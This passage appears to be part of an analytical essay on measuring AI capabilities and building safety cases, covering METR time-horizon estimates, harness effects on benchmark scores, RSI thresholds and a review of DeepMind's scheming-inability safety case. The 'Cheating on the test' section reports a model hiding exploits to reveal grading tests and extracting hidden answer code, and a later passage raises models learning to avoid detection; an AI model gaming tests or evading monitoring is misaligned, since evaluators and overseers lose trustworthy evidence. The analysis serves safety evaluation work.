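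In a post that month, METR (2026) showed how far other choices could move the result for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes treated as a success | About 9 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has not published | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, the analyst changed failures into successes, so the model is strictly better than the real one, yet its horizon is a quarter shorter, although its 80% horizon almost doubles. The standard curve flattens to fit a few failures on very easy tasks and becomes steeper without them. An update that only made a model more dependable on easy tasks could therefore look like a loss of capability and wrongly support an inability claim.

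The third row depends on a few published research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better on them than its predecessor, and Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the published tasks. METR suspects the drop shows how much influence a few tasks can have.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of the estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any figure from zero to 60%.

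Since May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which contains no task longer than 30 hours. One of the metric's main authors had already written in January that many people overstate its precision, in a note published by METR (2026).

Even within the reliable range, equal ratios of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster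 who extends a straight line through the first step could mistake the flat stretch for fast progress. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with every horizon, especially as test suites add longer tasks.

### Cheating on the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's test result depends on how METR scores such attempts.

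| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure describes what the model achieved within the rules. It may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task properly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks. Counting them as successes treats exploiting a flaw in the test environment as equivalent to many hours of engineering. The standard method is the least cautious of the three for claiming that a model is unable to do something, and it also counts any cheating that METR fails to detect as a success.

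METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It may well be right, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, which is what a safety test most needs to detect. OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve the report. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

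METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported overt misbehaviour such as the cheating, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Fewer recorded incidents can therefore mean either that the model is safer or that monitoring is less effective. METR says that an evaluation before release cannot determine which explanation is correct without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

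### Longer tasks and real work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's newest statement, published on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where success requires judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

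The longer tasks address the suite's shortage of tasks at the top of its range. The open-ended tasks address a different gap, since the earlier tasks had clear instructions and could be scored by software. Scoring by staff is closer to real work but makes the metric depend on human judgement again. The evaluations also cover only public models. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has three internal models that are better than any released to the public. A claim about the risk of AI research inside a company would have to cover such models.

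*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, relays OpenAI's own figures on research tasks that its staff gave to AI agents. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

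OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they moved from an even split between monitoring and coding jobs to four monitoring jobs for every coding job, the combined success rate would rise from 52% to 68% even if the agents had not improved. The rate could also fall if staff gave better agents harder work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, compares such records with the benchmark. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons people extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. These ratios are rough because Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and broken tools.

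Part of the gap arises because METR's contractors, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers, do not know the project beforehand. A task that takes them two hours may take an experienced employee far less time. The gap lowers the estimate of how much research the agents can take over today, but it is less reassuring about misuse or sabotage, where a model might need to succeed only once.

### One model with two scores

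A model runs inside software, often called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, passes on its actions and controls which parts of a long history remain available to it. METR compared two such set-ups when it changed its evaluation software. On the old tasks, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 122 minutes with the first and 164 with the second, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes only a small part of the overall change in its estimates to the software.

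The effect can be much larger. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The second harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed.

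The 62.7% score can be compared with those of other models that the foundation tested with the Standard harness. The 99.9% score measures GPT-6 Astra combined with OpenAI's features, which is closer to what a customer with access to both can achieve. It does not show that the model itself is that much better than a rival tested without comparable help.

Neither score measures safety, but the difference between them shows how wrong a safety case could be if it relied on a test with a plain harness to show that a model could not do some dangerous task. The developer would need to test with the best available harness and add a margin for better ones. A later improvement in the harness could invalidate the test even if the model stayed the same, just as a higher speed limit can invalidate a braking argument even if the detector stays the same.

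### Risk ratings in words

Developers often summarize their evidence in a qualitative rating. In its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, Anthropic rated risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. This difference means the newer model is more dangerous only if both ratings cover the same harm, uses and safeguards on the same scale. A rating for sabotage inside the company, for example, would not be comparable with one for misuse by customers.

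Even when two ratings cover the same harm, one may be higher because the model has shown a new capability or because the assessors' tests can no longer rule one out. The second reason is a change in what the assessors know about the model rather than in the model itself. The self-taxiing aircraft had the opposite problem, since its risk category stayed at 4D while its calculated risk rose by half. To use a model's rating as an indicator, readers need the system card to state what is being rated and what evidence would change the rating.

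Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much can depend on wording. The concern is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build better successors, leaving less time to check each one. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where Anthropic's AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this point. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

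METR then spent 11 weeks examining the question with access to internal data. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the threshold applies to the total pace, the central estimate is roughly at the threshold. If it applies only to AI's contribution, 80% of the additional progress gives a pace of about 1.8 times, just below the threshold. Cotra, in a comment that thezvi quotes, considers the threshold already crossed. The range extends so far on both sides of the threshold that a yes/no answer is much less informative than the estimate.

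The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. According to Rodriguez, METR ruled out additional computing power. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growing spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot resolve this from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

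### A safety case without a defined system

A full safety case should make such definitions explicit. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company argues that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests show Gemini does not have both.

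*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that six outside reviewers, after about four person-months of work, could not establish exactly which system the safety case covers. "AI model" might mean the language model alone, or also its harness, memory, tools and guardrails. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores illustrate why this ambiguity matters.

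The environment was also unclear. The case applies to "internal deployment" but does not specify which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. Barrett and colleagues point out that this could mean a research group or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Gmail. The case does not define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers supplied their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

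These gaps limit the conclusions the tests can support. The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in deployment, where it may have other tools and more accumulated context.

The case also lacked an expiry condition. According to the model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level either. The required margin depends on the rate of progress. If a capability doubles every four months, as METR's horizon recently did, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in a six-month interval. Barrett and colleagues add that situational awareness makes a model more useful, so the developer will be working to increase one of the abilities whose absence the safety case relies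 on. They want the case to include a sub-argument about which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case for a deployment decision or meant it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for deployment decisions. They also attribute the gaps to the state of the field and commend DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument.

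### Updating the case during deployment

Several researchers propose safety cases that developers update continuously. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* builds on earlier ideas for dynamic safety-case management systems and divides the work among three tools. A builder adds the results of risk assessments, tests and operational monitoring to the case with each new version. A validator lets a government body or accredited third party check whether the evidence is authentic and the controls still work. A registry stores the approved versions so auditors can trace what changed.

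Such a system would at least expose outdated evidence, like test results from an earlier harness. Outdated evidence is harder to detect for a company that builds its product on somebody else's model. *A Structured Approach* notes that the supplier may update the model without notice, so the company cannot freeze the version it assessed. The company would have to require notice in its contract, or repeat a fixed set of tests often enough to detect a change.

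The more serious objection is that general-purpose AI, unlike civil aviation, has no accepted failure rate from which to derive thresholds. Barrett and colleagues had to invent a definition of severe harm before they could review the case, and their definition does not determine how often such harm would be tolerable. A monitoring system can compare a live metric with a threshold every minute, but without an accepted failure rate, the choice of threshold is a matter of judgement.

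One response is to require that a model be no worse than whatever people already use. As *A Structured Approach* points out, the existing systems often never received formal certification, so "no worse" may not mean safe. Comparing each model with its predecessor can also let risk accumulate. If every release may be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6 even though each passes its own check. This is practical drift at the level of whole models. METR's judgement that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an incremental improvement is sound for one step, but repeating the argument for each new model would require a fixed reference point.

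A second response is to treat the threshold only as a deadline for putting protections in place. Anthropic, for example, has committed to having certain protections by the time AI research speeds up 2-fold, without claiming that a 1.9-fold speed-up is tolerably safe and a 2-fold one is not. A developer can set such a threshold without an accepted failure rate, and outsiders can check whether the protections exist when the metric reaches it. They still need other evidence to judge whether the protections are sufficient, and they need to know whether the measurement is precise enough to show if the company has reached the threshold.
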